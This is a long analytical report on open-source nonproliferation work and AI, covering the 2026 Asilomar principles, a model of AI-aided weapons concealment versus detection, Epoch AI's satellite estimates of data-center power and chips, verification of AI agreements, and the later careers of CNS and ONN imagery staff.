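The principle's goals can conflict, too. Open-source analysis is persuasive because anyone can repeat it, but publishing a detection model also helps those it is meant to catch. If an analyst released a program that identifies running reactors by their warm roofs, a government with a secret reactor could try different kinds of insulation on a test building, photograph each with a thermal camera, and run the pictures through the program until it classified the building as idle. Keeping the model secret would prevent this,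 but then a government accused on the basis of the model's output could fairly ask why anyone should believe it. One compromise would be to let a few trusted laboratories test the model and publish only its error rates. Berke and colleagues don't say how to make this choice.

People who had worked with open sources would recognize these problems. Melissa Hanham, for example, had faced a similar choice over her measurements of a North Korean warhead. But the principle doesn't mention satellite images, trade records or open sources, and nuclear inspectors or laboratory scientists could have raised the same concerns.

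In a later, more detailed article, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) suggest that machine learning could help analysts notice changes in satellite images of sensitive sites, citing Yanliang Pan's survey of such methods. Software could also combine weak signs from different sources, such as unusual purchases and orders for biological materials. Digital twins, detailed virtual copies of facilities, could help inspectors prepare better questions before a visit. The article presents all of these as aids to human judgment.

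### Who wrote them

The named authors are Allison Berke, Stephen Herzog, Yanliang Pan, William Potter and Douglas Shaw. Berke runs CNS's chemical and biological weapons program. Herzog, a political scientist, directs the center's Vermont office. Potter still leads CNS. Shaw, a nonresident scholar at the center, appeared on the conference program as an independent consultant. Shaw had also co-written a 2025 study of AI and nuclear security for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. CNS listed Pan as a research assistant in 2023, and Pan later wrote the survey of machine-learning methods.

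The same five people took part in the closing session. Potter moderated, Pan spoke on gaps in knowledge, Berke on governing AI in biology, Herzog on the nuclear side and Shaw on future principles. The only other speaker, Zoe Gastelum of Sandia, covered past principles. She is not an author, though she had trained Sandia's cooling-tower network and so had more direct experience of building image-recognition models than any of the five.

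Lewis, Lair and Stewart are not authors either. They may still have influenced the text, since the authors drew on two days of discussion, but nobody has published a record of who suggested what. Stewart, in particular, was on a panel about reducing risks and had written CNS's framework for judging whether language models help weapons makers. Lewis's former imagery team had worked with Planet for years, which may help explain why the company's head came to Monterey Bay and sat on a panel with him.

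The data teams seem to have had a small part. Pan is the only author with published work on machine learning for open-source analysis, and that work surveys methods rather than describing a system Pan built. For the conference, CNS mainly needed a donor from among Middlebury's graduates and the ability to bring together UN officials, former US policymakers, laboratory scientists and AI company staff. CNS had been doing that kind of work long before it had an imagery team.

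### The research behind the principles

Herzog's main research on AI and proliferation also began elsewhere, at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a race between technologies that help a state hide a weapons program and technologies that help others find it. AI belongs to both groups. A language model might guide inexperienced engineers through weapon design, while image-recognition software might spot the building where they work.

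Herzog and David Allison, a political scientist at Yale, score concealment (P) and detection (D) on an arbitrary scale. In 2025, concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50. Their Relative Advantage Index, P − D, therefore starts at −30, meaning detection is well ahead.

They expect concealment to improve smoothly, because companies keep making general-purpose AI better for commercial reasons. The concealment score follows an S-shaped curve, P = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt)), where t is the number of years since 2025 and g is the growth rate. The score rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off near 120, since even a perfect design assistant can't supply enriched uranium. Detection improves in jumps, because governments have tended to improve it only after a shock such as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991. In the standard case, the detection score rises by 5 points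 in year three and 4 in year seven.

Another formula converts the gap between the scores into a chance of detection. That chance is slightly above 50 percent when the scores are equal and changes quickly when either side gets a few points ahead, but it never falls below 10 percent. Allison and Herzog also assume one secret attempt to build a bomb every 20 years on average, based on about ten technically advanced states, each with a 0.5 percent chance of trying in a given year (10 × 0.005 = 0.05 attempts a year).

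In the slowest of the three cases, concealment doubles about every three years at first and overtakes detection after 6.3 years. Before then, detection catches almost every attempt in the model. Over the decade, an average of 0.17 attempts go undetected, which means a 16 percent chance of at least one (1 − e^(−0.17)).

Allison and Herzog then test two changes. In the first, a detection "moonshot", governments improve detection by 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six and make it more sensitive. In the second, opportunism, up to four times as many states try to build a bomb once concealment is far ahead of detection. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

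| Growth of concealment | First doubling time | Standard detection | Moonshot | Opportunism | Moonshot and opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early spending on detection can contain the risk if AI improves at a moderate pace. In the fastest case, governments would gain more by controlling the AI models and reducing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons. The sixth Asilomar principle also includes the idea of reducing those reasons. But Allison and Herzog also propose export controls on powerful models that anyone can download, and the principle on developers contains nothing so specific.

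### How much the model can show

The finding that better detection can't keep up with the fastest AI follows largely from the limits that Allison and Herzog chose. Concealment can reach 120, while even the moonshot raises detection only to 82, so concealment must eventually overtake detection if it grows fast enough. The moonshot delays the crossover by about four months, from 1.1 to 1.4 years. With one attempt every 20 years and a 10 percent minimum chance of detection, the model can't produce more than 0.45 undetected attempts in a decade without opportunism, and the fastest case already produces 0.40.

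The starting point is also too favorable to detection. With detection 30 points ahead, the formula gives a chance of discovery above 99.99 percent today, although Allison and Herzog say they matched it to the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90 percent of significant diversions of nuclear material. Such a high chance is hard to believe when inspectors largely missed Iraq's program before 1991. To check the number of attempts, Allison and Herzog count secret programs discovered since then, which leaves out any that stayed secret.

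One of their claims about policy doesn't follow from the formulas. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest case. In the model, the risk is proportional to the chance of escaping detection at that minimum, so it would fall by only about 6 percent (0.85 ÷ 0.90 = 0.94). In their separate sensitivity test, lowering the minimum from 25 to 5 percent raises the risk by about a quarter, which is consistent with the smaller effect.

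In the model, detectors also get only one chance to notice each attempt, although a real weapons program lasts for years. An undetected attempt may still fail. The specialists whom Bajema and Zarka surveyed doubted that AI could replace the materials, equipment and practical skill a program needs. In response to similar doubts, Allison and Herzog argue that general-purpose AI spreads faster than earlier technologies because many people in a country already know how to use it. They cite Ukraine's hobby drone racers, who became the core of its military drone operations.

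Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organize thinking, not as a forecast, and published an interactive version so readers can change the numbers. It is useful for showing that the timing of better detection can matter more than its size. In the model, when AI improves quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size. But the two chose the scores for plausibility and did not estimate them from satellite images, trade records or tests of AI models. Open-source teams could have supplied some of that evidence, for instance by measuring how often analysts find known sites with and without AI tools.

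### Restraint as a process

The *Nonproliferation Review*, the journal of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), published a special issue on AI and weapons of mass destruction in 2026. Besides Pan's survey, it includes Allison's article on AI in nuclear weapons systems and an article on nuclear terrorism. Herzog's essay, "From Proliferation to Restraint", argues for what its subtitle calls a "process-based approach". CNS describes it as an account of the many ways AI is reshaping the politics of these weapons.

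Shaw and colleagues explain the preference in the principles for a continuing process over a treaty. Traditional arms control limits things that inspectors can count, such as missiles. AI has its main effects through the systems people put it into, and the same model can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory. They therefore favor "anticipatory arms control", meaning restraint that begins before a technology becomes part of military systems and too useful to give up.

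Treaty talks had also made little progress on AI. Herzog and colleagues note that the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. But at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed specific language on AI-related nuclear risks from the final draft, and the conference still ended without an agreed document.

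A voluntary process can move faster than this, but the comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference is weaker than readers might expect from the name. The biologists there were discussing limits on their own experiments, whereas none of the five people who wrote the 2026 principles builds AI models. The principles will therefore have an effect only if developers and governments choose to follow them.

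### Reception since June

Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and multiple states have endorsed the need for a continuing Asilomar Process. They don't name the companies or states. Supporting more meetings also commits a company to much less than adopting the principles would. There is no public sign that a developer has changed its testing or that a government has written any of the seven principles into policy. Most known citations come from the authors' own articles.

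Critics have attacked the wider idea of international limits on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) stress that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States, China and others are investing so much in it. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), James Lewis (not Jeffrey Lewis of CNS) rejects calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". These objections apply mainly to binding agreements between rival states, and less to a company testing its own model before release, which needs no treaty.

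Other groups are working on the same problem. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), issued in July, has its own principles on AI and nuclear weapons and invokes Pope Leo XIV. In November, Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, published *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), which announced a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. The center thinks there may be more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons meet than elsewhere in either field.

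Herzog has since proposed something similar on a small scale. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the United States and China would spend six months testing whether AI can help better protect civilian nuclear materials and facilities against theft, sabotage and terrorism. Unlike most of the principles, the pilot would make clear who has to act and could produce a result that both countries can check.

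CNS plans a second Asilomar conference for April 2027 with UNIDIR and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, whose director, Andrew Reddie, spoke at the first. Shaw and colleagues want it to include more people from outside the West, as well as companies and investors that don't yet consider nuclear and biological restraint their responsibility.

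## Satellite monitoring of AI data centers

In the principles it published after its 2026 Asilomar conference, CNS asks AI companies to assess new capabilities before release. Outsiders can rarely observe that process, but they can observe the buildings where companies train and run the models. An AI data center holds thousands of specialized chips, which turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. It needs a large power supply, cooling equipment and usually rows of emergency generators, and most of this equipment stands outdoors. Imagery analysts have long looked for similar clues at reactors and enrichment plants.

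Epoch AI opened its Frontier Data Centers Hub, a free database of AI data centers, in November 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the database began with 13 large US sites that had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain said that insiders have a lot of private data about the industry that most other people lack.

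### Finding a site

The search usually starts with text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other databases and the group's own earlier research on chip clusters as sources. In one case, staff read that Amazon was building data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land, and the buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. CNS had found Kangson in a similar way, from a place name and a list of expected features.

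Warehouses and factories can also be huge and flat-roofed, so Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, are plainer boxes in a row along the walls. The substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid, usually looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables in the United States, but in China it's often inside its own building.

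Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse to show cooling fans, but they are taken often enough to establish when land was cleared and roofs were finished. To count fans, Epoch AI needs pixels of 30 centimeters or less. It buys existing images from companies such as Airbus and Vantor, and sometimes pays for a satellite to take a new one. It also uses video and heat images from drones to check whether a site is running.

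Permits fill many of the gaps in satellite imagery. US data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the number and size of the generators, the number of planned buildings and even blueprints. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, in which case adding up the generators' capacities gives its peak power. This estimate is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than they would need to run fully. Still, weapons analysts seldom have anything as useful as these permits, because governments don't publish blueprints of the enrichment plants they hide.

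### From fans to megawatts

A site's cooling equipment must be able to remove about as much heat as its computers produce, so cooling capacity is a good indication of electrical power. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted formulas that predict how much heat a unit can remove from features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. It has separate formulas for air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils, and for cooling towers, which evaporate water.

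One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The formula gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 15 MW per fan. A permit lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 MW by standard industry conversions.

Not all of a site's electricity reaches the computers. Epoch AI calls the part that does "IT power", and the rest goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. The calculation has two steps:

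IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak ratio of total power to IT power

Epoch AI assumes a peak ratio of total power to IT power of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run the most efficient sites, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. Cooling capacity should be between IT power and total power, so the Omaha building's cooling capacity of 210.5 MW implies an IT power between 175 MW (210.5 ÷ 1.2) and 210.5 MW.

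Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it obtained the true capacity. In other cases it compared the model's results with a different estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, and they were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, after larger errors at first, so these comparisons don't test it on new cases. More cautiously, Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 300 MW, that is a range of about 214 to 420 MW.

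All these figures assume that the analyst has correctly identified the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and got 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. The model also doesn't cover some standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI compares several sources where it can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of total power per building, some from direct reports and others inferred from cooling or chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

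### From megawatts to chips

If a company has disclosed the number and type of chips it installed, Epoch AI can calculate both computing capacity and power. It trusts this method more than counting cooling fans, but usually has to estimate the chips from the power instead.

For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.74 to account for memory, networking and other equipment. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would therefore account for 1,740 watts, and a site with 100 MW of IT power could run about 57,500 of them (100,000,000 ÷ 1,740). That would equal about 115,000 H100s if each chip were twice as fast as an H100, but only 57,500 if each were as fast as an H100, and the building would look the same from above in either case.

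Epoch AI infers the type of chip at a site from its separate estimates of which chips each company owns, allowing three months between sale and use. For a Google site that was running in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own chips. The chip type greatly affects the estimate of computing capacity. Epoch AI lists Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, as the largest in the world by IT power, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI and now listed under SpaceXAI, has 946 MW but more computing capacity, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents compared with New Carlisle's 818,000. That is almost 50 percent more computing capacity per megawatt, and the difference comes from assumptions and reports about the chips.

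### The hub after a year

By late 2026 the hub had grown from 13 sites to 96, with 15,100 MW of IT power and 19,600 MW of total power. Epoch AI estimated on December 3 that these sites had 46 percent (90 percent confidence interval: 30 to 79 percent) of the world's AI computing capacity, up from about 15 percent at the launch. The hub omits many sites below 100 MW. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make the coverage more balanced. The fifth-largest site by IT power is in Malaysia.

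At the launch, Epoch AI named five sites that would probably pass 1,000 MW of total power during 2026. The table compares those forecasts with the hub's later figures. Epoch AI puts total power at 20 to 50 percent above IT power, which gives the range in the last column.

| Site | Forecast for passing 1,000 MW | IT power, late 2026 | Implied total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January | 1,037 MW | 1,244–1,556 MW |
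| Colossus 2 | February | 946 MW | 1,135–1,419 MW |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (apparently now "Fairwater Atlanta") | March | 636 MW | 763–954 MW |
| Meta Prometheus | May | at most 473 MW | at most 710 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July | 824 MW | 989–1,236 MW |

The figure for Prometheus is an upper limit, because the site isn't among the five largest and the fifth has 473 MW. By these numbers, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had passed the mark, Abilene probably had, and the other two had not. Epoch AI had also expected Colossus 2 to have the most computing capacity in 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. It does, but with about a fifth less than forecast. Part of any shortfall may come from changes to Epoch AI's models over the year rather than from slow building. Epoch AI also relies on permits for future plans, and those plans can change.

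### A press release in Ajman

The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model similar to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI had published its calculations but little advice on how to read the images. Christina Krawec, an imagery analyst who had worked on the hub, tried to provide that advice in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published in 2026. The study covers hyperscale data centers, those with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 MW. It explains, for example, that cooling towers have a few large fans while air-cooled chillers have many small ones, which is the most important distinction when estimating power from the fans.

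Krawec's first case is a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company Khazna announced it in October 2024 as the largest in the region, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. Krawec compared the company's statements with free images taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

Khazna's first statement, on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground was accurate. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image from November shows that the line was the start of a road. Two fenced construction yards were already visible in May, before any official announcement confirmed the location.

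On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the data center's steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and bare ground in the eastern part of the site, and Krawec concludes that the steel could not have been complete. Builders can do a lot in the 18 days between that image and the statement, so the images taken afterward are stronger evidence. In late May and June, workers were still laying pale material, probably concrete, over the foundation. The metal frame was nearing completion only on August 22, when part of the eastern end still had none. Krawec acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but if it meant the frame, the statement was about four months early.

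Khazna also pushed back the center's opening date. In October 2024 it promised that the center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was giving December 2026 as the date for an "initial project phase". Such projects usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Counted from the announcement, that would mean an opening between April 2026 and April 2027, which was reason to doubt the first date even without satellite images. The images added evidence of how far behind the work was, months before the missed deadline.

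### Power and turbines at Colossus

The second case is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, which was already running and had a stated capacity of 200,000 AI chips. Its three substations allow a rough estimate of its power. In July 2024, the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a Google Earth image marking an existing 8 MW substation and the site of a future 150 MW one. A third substation appears in an image from October 2025. It is about the same size as the second, so Krawec inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. Together the three would supply about 308 MW (8 + 150 + 150).

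The utility had said in May 2025 that the site was receiving 150 MW, with 8 from the old substation and 142 from the new one, and that it expected to supply another 150 MW that fall. The estimate was less than 3 percent above the resulting total of 300 MW. Krawec knew the second substation's rating from the utility and used the image only to see that the third was similar, so the image alone would not have produced the estimate. The utility had also announced the total five months before the satellite took the picture, so the match shows that the sources agree but doesn't show that an analyst could have predicted the figure.

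Counting the cooling equipment gives a much less precise estimate. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and Epoch AI's method puts the site's power at roughly 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the expected 300 MW, but the 300 MW covers only grid power, and xAI also had gas turbines on the site. If the grid and the turbines supplied the computers at the same time, the cooling equipment would have to handle more than 300 MW.

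Those turbines are the best evidence that overhead pictures can change what a company does. According to Krawec, xAI was eligible for permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and in July it got approval for 15 permanent turbines. Krawec counted 12 in a satellite image from October 2025. Satellite images could also have shown the first violation, but here people hired a plane to look at a site they already suspected. Anyone with the permit could then compare the number of turbines in the photographs with the number allowed, which is much easier than estimating megawatts from fans.

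### Krawec's route to AI monitoring

Krawec worked in nuclear nonproliferation before working on AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Krawec has a bachelor's degree in international relations and music from Stanford and a master's in nonproliferation and international security from King's College London, and previously worked for the IAEA, the US Department of Defense and Google. Krawec also founded Earthnote, a consulting company that analyzes satellite images and other open sources for US laboratories, think tanks, universities and technology companies.

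Krawec then moved into AI governance through two fellowships. Krawec joined Epoch AI's project through the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which places people on AI safety projects, and helped analyze and label the hub's satellite images. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, then funded the study through its fall 2025 fellowship. Matt Korda, who had found one of the Chinese silo fields, and Oliver Stephenson helped the Federation of American Scientists publish the study.

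Neither CNS nor ONN appears in Krawec's biography or in the study's acknowledgments. King's College London hosted Ian Stewart's Project Alpha, but there is no sign that Krawec worked with it. The biography gives no dates or job titles, so it isn't clear in which job Krawec learned to read satellite images, or whether Krawec's work at the IAEA involved them.

The skill of interpreting images carried over from nuclear monitoring to AI data centers. Krawec reports years of professional experience in interpreting images, refers readers to the federation's guide to images of a Chinese reactor for the basics, and uses a labeled picture of that reactor to show what analysts look for. The steps for tracking construction, from clearing and foundations to the steel frame, roof and cooling equipment, would work almost as well for an enrichment hall. This link between nuclear imagery and AI governance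 is better documented than any at CNS or ONN, but it comes from one analyst's career and organizations devoted to AI, not from a weapons research center that decided to extend its work.

The hub did not depend on nuclear analysts for its central idea either. Epoch AI derived its cooling formulas from manufacturers' specifications, and it points to similar research on buildings in cities. SemiAnalysis developed its own imagery-based model for business clients. AI researchers would probably have monitored data centers from space without help from the nonproliferation field, though perhaps with more mistakes like the one at Fairwater.

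### What images leave out

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had already written a broad study of the data center industry when they argued in late 2024, a year before the hub opened, that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to Krawec's summary of their argument, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they use.

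Krawec accepts that satellite images cannot show chips indoors, but argues that they are still valuable for independently checking visible equipment and construction, and for roughly estimating a site's capacity. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. Krawec disagrees with Heim and Pilz less than it may seem, because they were asking how well images measure computing power, while Krawec mostly asks whether a company has built what it said it would.

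Epoch AI's later results count against the objection as it applies to power. Its power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, which is crude but accurate enough to easily distinguish a 100 MW site from a 500 MW one.

The objection is much stronger for chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. At that rate, the cooling-based power range for Colossus is consistent with about 170,000 to 420,000 H100s. Epoch AI usually gets the number and type of chips from other sources. According to 404 Media, Epoch based its late 2025 estimate of 110,000 working Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 on how finished the turbines looked and on earlier posts by Musk, which satellite images could not have corrected if they were wrong.

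New chips in an old building are the hardest change to detect. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, and projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds while computing capacity more than quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt. An observer who saw only the added cooling would miss most of the increase in computing capacity. A company could also replace old chips with faster ones that use the same power, without having to change anything outside the building.

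Images also can't show who is using a data center. AI developers often rent capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon under secret agreements, so even a perfect estimate for a building may not reveal who is training models there.

Thermal images could help show whether a site is running, which is hard to tell from ordinary images once construction ends. SatVu launched its second high-resolution thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. Its images have pixels as small as 3.5 meters. But heat does not show what kind of computers produce it. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a site whose machines are not used for AI. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, some as large as 500 MW.

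### Checking an AI agreement

Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit or monitor the training of powerful AI models. None is in force, but researchers have begun to work out how governments could check compliance. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) cite a nuclear precedent, the IAEA's use of satellite images to assess what states tell it and to plan inspections.

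The simplest use of satellites would be to check declarations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives them this role because they can reveal large discrepancies without anyone entering the site. If a government declared a 100 MW data center and images showed cooling equipment for 300 MW, the gap would be well outside Epoch AI's usual error and would justify questions. Cooling for 120 MW would prove nothing, because the difference could be estimation error. Images could also give early warning, since the sites in the hub's first version took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1,000 MW.

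Finding undeclared sites would be harder. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data and methods to estimate the smallest data center that each detection method can find. They conclude that satellites work as a first filter down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size would need large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square meters. A 1 MW site could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW site would fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

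The 10 MW limit rests on a single test, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. A classifier by Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report the classifier's recall but not its false-alarm rate, which would matter a great deal in a search of a whole country. In the United States, about 30,000 of every million commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, while Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the whole world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. Analysts could rule out most of the other buildings by the size of their cooling equipment but would need more evidence about the rest. Krawec is more doubtful than Koopmanschap and Barten and thinks it may not be feasible to find even hyperscale sites without some prior information about where they are.

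A government that wanted to cheat could also split training across several small sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each that train one model together over a network. Each would need about 6 MW, making it too small for satellites to identify reliably, and a state could afford the setup even if it cost 30 percent more than a single site. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onward as well as watching for construction. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though sites at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

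Permits help Epoch AI monitor data centers, but they would be less useful for verifying an international agreement, because a government hiding a data center would not publish them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites. The images could help inspectors choose which buildings to enter, and once inside, inspectors could count and identify the chips.

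## Where the technical staff went

Christina Krawec applied imagery skills from nuclear monitoring to AI data centers, but she did not come to that work through CNS or ONN. If the data teams at those two centers led people into AI governance, some of their staff should hold AI posts by now. One rough check is to list those staff and look up where they work.

### Thirteen people

The table lists people who, according to an institution or a publication, did imagery, data or machine-learning work at CNS or ONN between about 2016 and 2023. It includes graduate assistants and directors who did such work themselves, but not undergraduates. It is surely incomplete, because centers don't always name the person who processed an image. Information about current jobs comes only from the websites of employers and research institutions.

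Most of the people named here worked on projects already described. The podcast episode *How Open-Source Intelligence Can Unlock Nuclear Secrets* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2023) featured Marcy Fowler of ONN and David Schmerler and Decker Eveleth of CNS. In *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing*, Lewis (2021) thanked Steven De La Fuente, Michael Duitsman and Ben Mueller for helping to analyze radar images of a Russian missile launch site.

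| Person | Work at CNS or ONN | Present post |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Lewis | Directed the CNS imagery team | Stanford; Foreign Policy Research Institute |
| Michael Duitsman | Imagery, CNS | Foreign Policy Research Institute |
| Decker Eveleth | Imagery, CNS (graduate assistant) | Associate research analyst, CNA |
| Ian Stewart | Text processing with language models, CNS | Executive director, CNS Washington office |
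| Marcy Fowler | Research and analysis manager, ONN | Deputy director, ONN |
| Jaewoo Shin | Statistics, machine learning and imagery, ONN | Senior analyst, ONN |
| Tianran Xu | Measurement from photographs and imagery, ONN | Senior analyst, ONN |
| Melissa Hanham | Geo4Nonpro at CNS; Datayo at ONN | Unknown |
| David Schmerler | Imagery and 3D modeling, CNS | Unknown |
| Catherine Dill | Imagery, CNS | Unknown |
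| Grace Liu | Imagery and translation, CNS | Unknown |
| Steven De La Fuente | Image processing, CNS | Unknown |
| Ben Mueller | Imagery, CNS | Unknown |

Seven of the 13 work in nuclear analysis, counting Stewart, whose center also covers other weapons. The main jobs of the other six are unknown. None of the 13 is known to have a main job in government, industry or AI governance. Two of the seven also do some AI governance work. Lewis belongs to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, and Stewart writes on AI policy and export controls.

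The people with the most marketable technical experience stayed in the nuclear field. According to Open Nuclear Network's profile *Marcy R. Fowler*, she was a web developer before she spent nearly a decade at the IAEA, where she worked with programmers on two of its analysis systems. Jaewoo Shin once described machine learning as part of his job, but Open Nuclear Network's profile *Jaewoo Shin* now gives his specialty as open-source information and remote sensing. It also lists a master's in nuclear safeguards from the Polytechnic University of Milan, so he added to his political science training by learning more about inspections rather than AI. The profile *Decker Eveleth* at CNA, a US research organization, lists his subjects as nuclear policy, illicit activity and remote sensing.

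### The imagery team leaves Monterey

In the largest move, a whole team went from one nuclear program to another. In September 2025, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a Philadelphia think tank, made Lewis and Sam Lair fellows while both still worked at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS). In February 2026, CNS still had Lewis, Lair, Schmerler, Duitsman, De La Fuente and John Ford on its staff list. By August, all six names were gone from its *Experts* page.

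Four of them had moved to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI). *FPRI Launches New Initiative for Deterrence and Arms Control* (July 23, 2026) names Lewis as the initiative's leader and Duitsman, Ford, Lair and Seth Hosford as full-time staff. FPRI's president, Aaron Stein, had co-hosted the Arms Control Wonk podcast with Lewis for more than a decade, and both men described the move as an extension of that partnership. Middlebury's decision to close the degree programs in which Lewis taught may also have played a part, though neither mentioned it.

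The work has hardly changed. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Iranian Missile Production Infrastructure after Epic Fury* (2026), Lair, Hosford, Duitsman and Ford compared satellite images of three Iranian missile production sites that the United States and Israel had attacked. They found signs of underground activity but little progress in clearing debris or rebuilding on the surface. One of the sites was Shahroud, where a Geo4Nonpro user had once marked scorched ground. The launch announcement promised new tools for following nuclear developments and didn't mention AI governance.

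The Center for Nonproliferation Studies kept its AI work but lost most of the people who analyzed satellite images. In November 2026, its *Experts by Location* listed only one person with satellite imagery in their title, Renny Babiarz, a nonresident senior fellow. Two other nonresidents, Alice Saltini and Allison Berke, had AI in their titles, and neither came from the imagery team. Berke, first author of the Asilomar principles, had been on the resident staff until at least August, so the center was losing AI staff too.

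### Why the count proves little

If the six people counted as unknown had all gone into AI governance, the share would be 46 percent instead of zero. The count also relies on institutional web pages. Think tanks want their analysts to be quoted and give each of them a page, but intelligence agencies and satellite companies usually don't. The count will therefore find people who stayed in public research and miss many who left it, so the zeros for government and industry are very weak evidence that nobody went there.

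Seven known cases would be too few to estimate how many such staff go into AI governance, even if they were a random sample. If 35 percent of all such staff eventually took AI governance jobs, a random sample of seven would still include none who did about one time in 20 (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). The seven cases were also not independent. Lewis and Duitsman moved together, and three others stayed at ONN, so the table records fewer than seven separate decisions.

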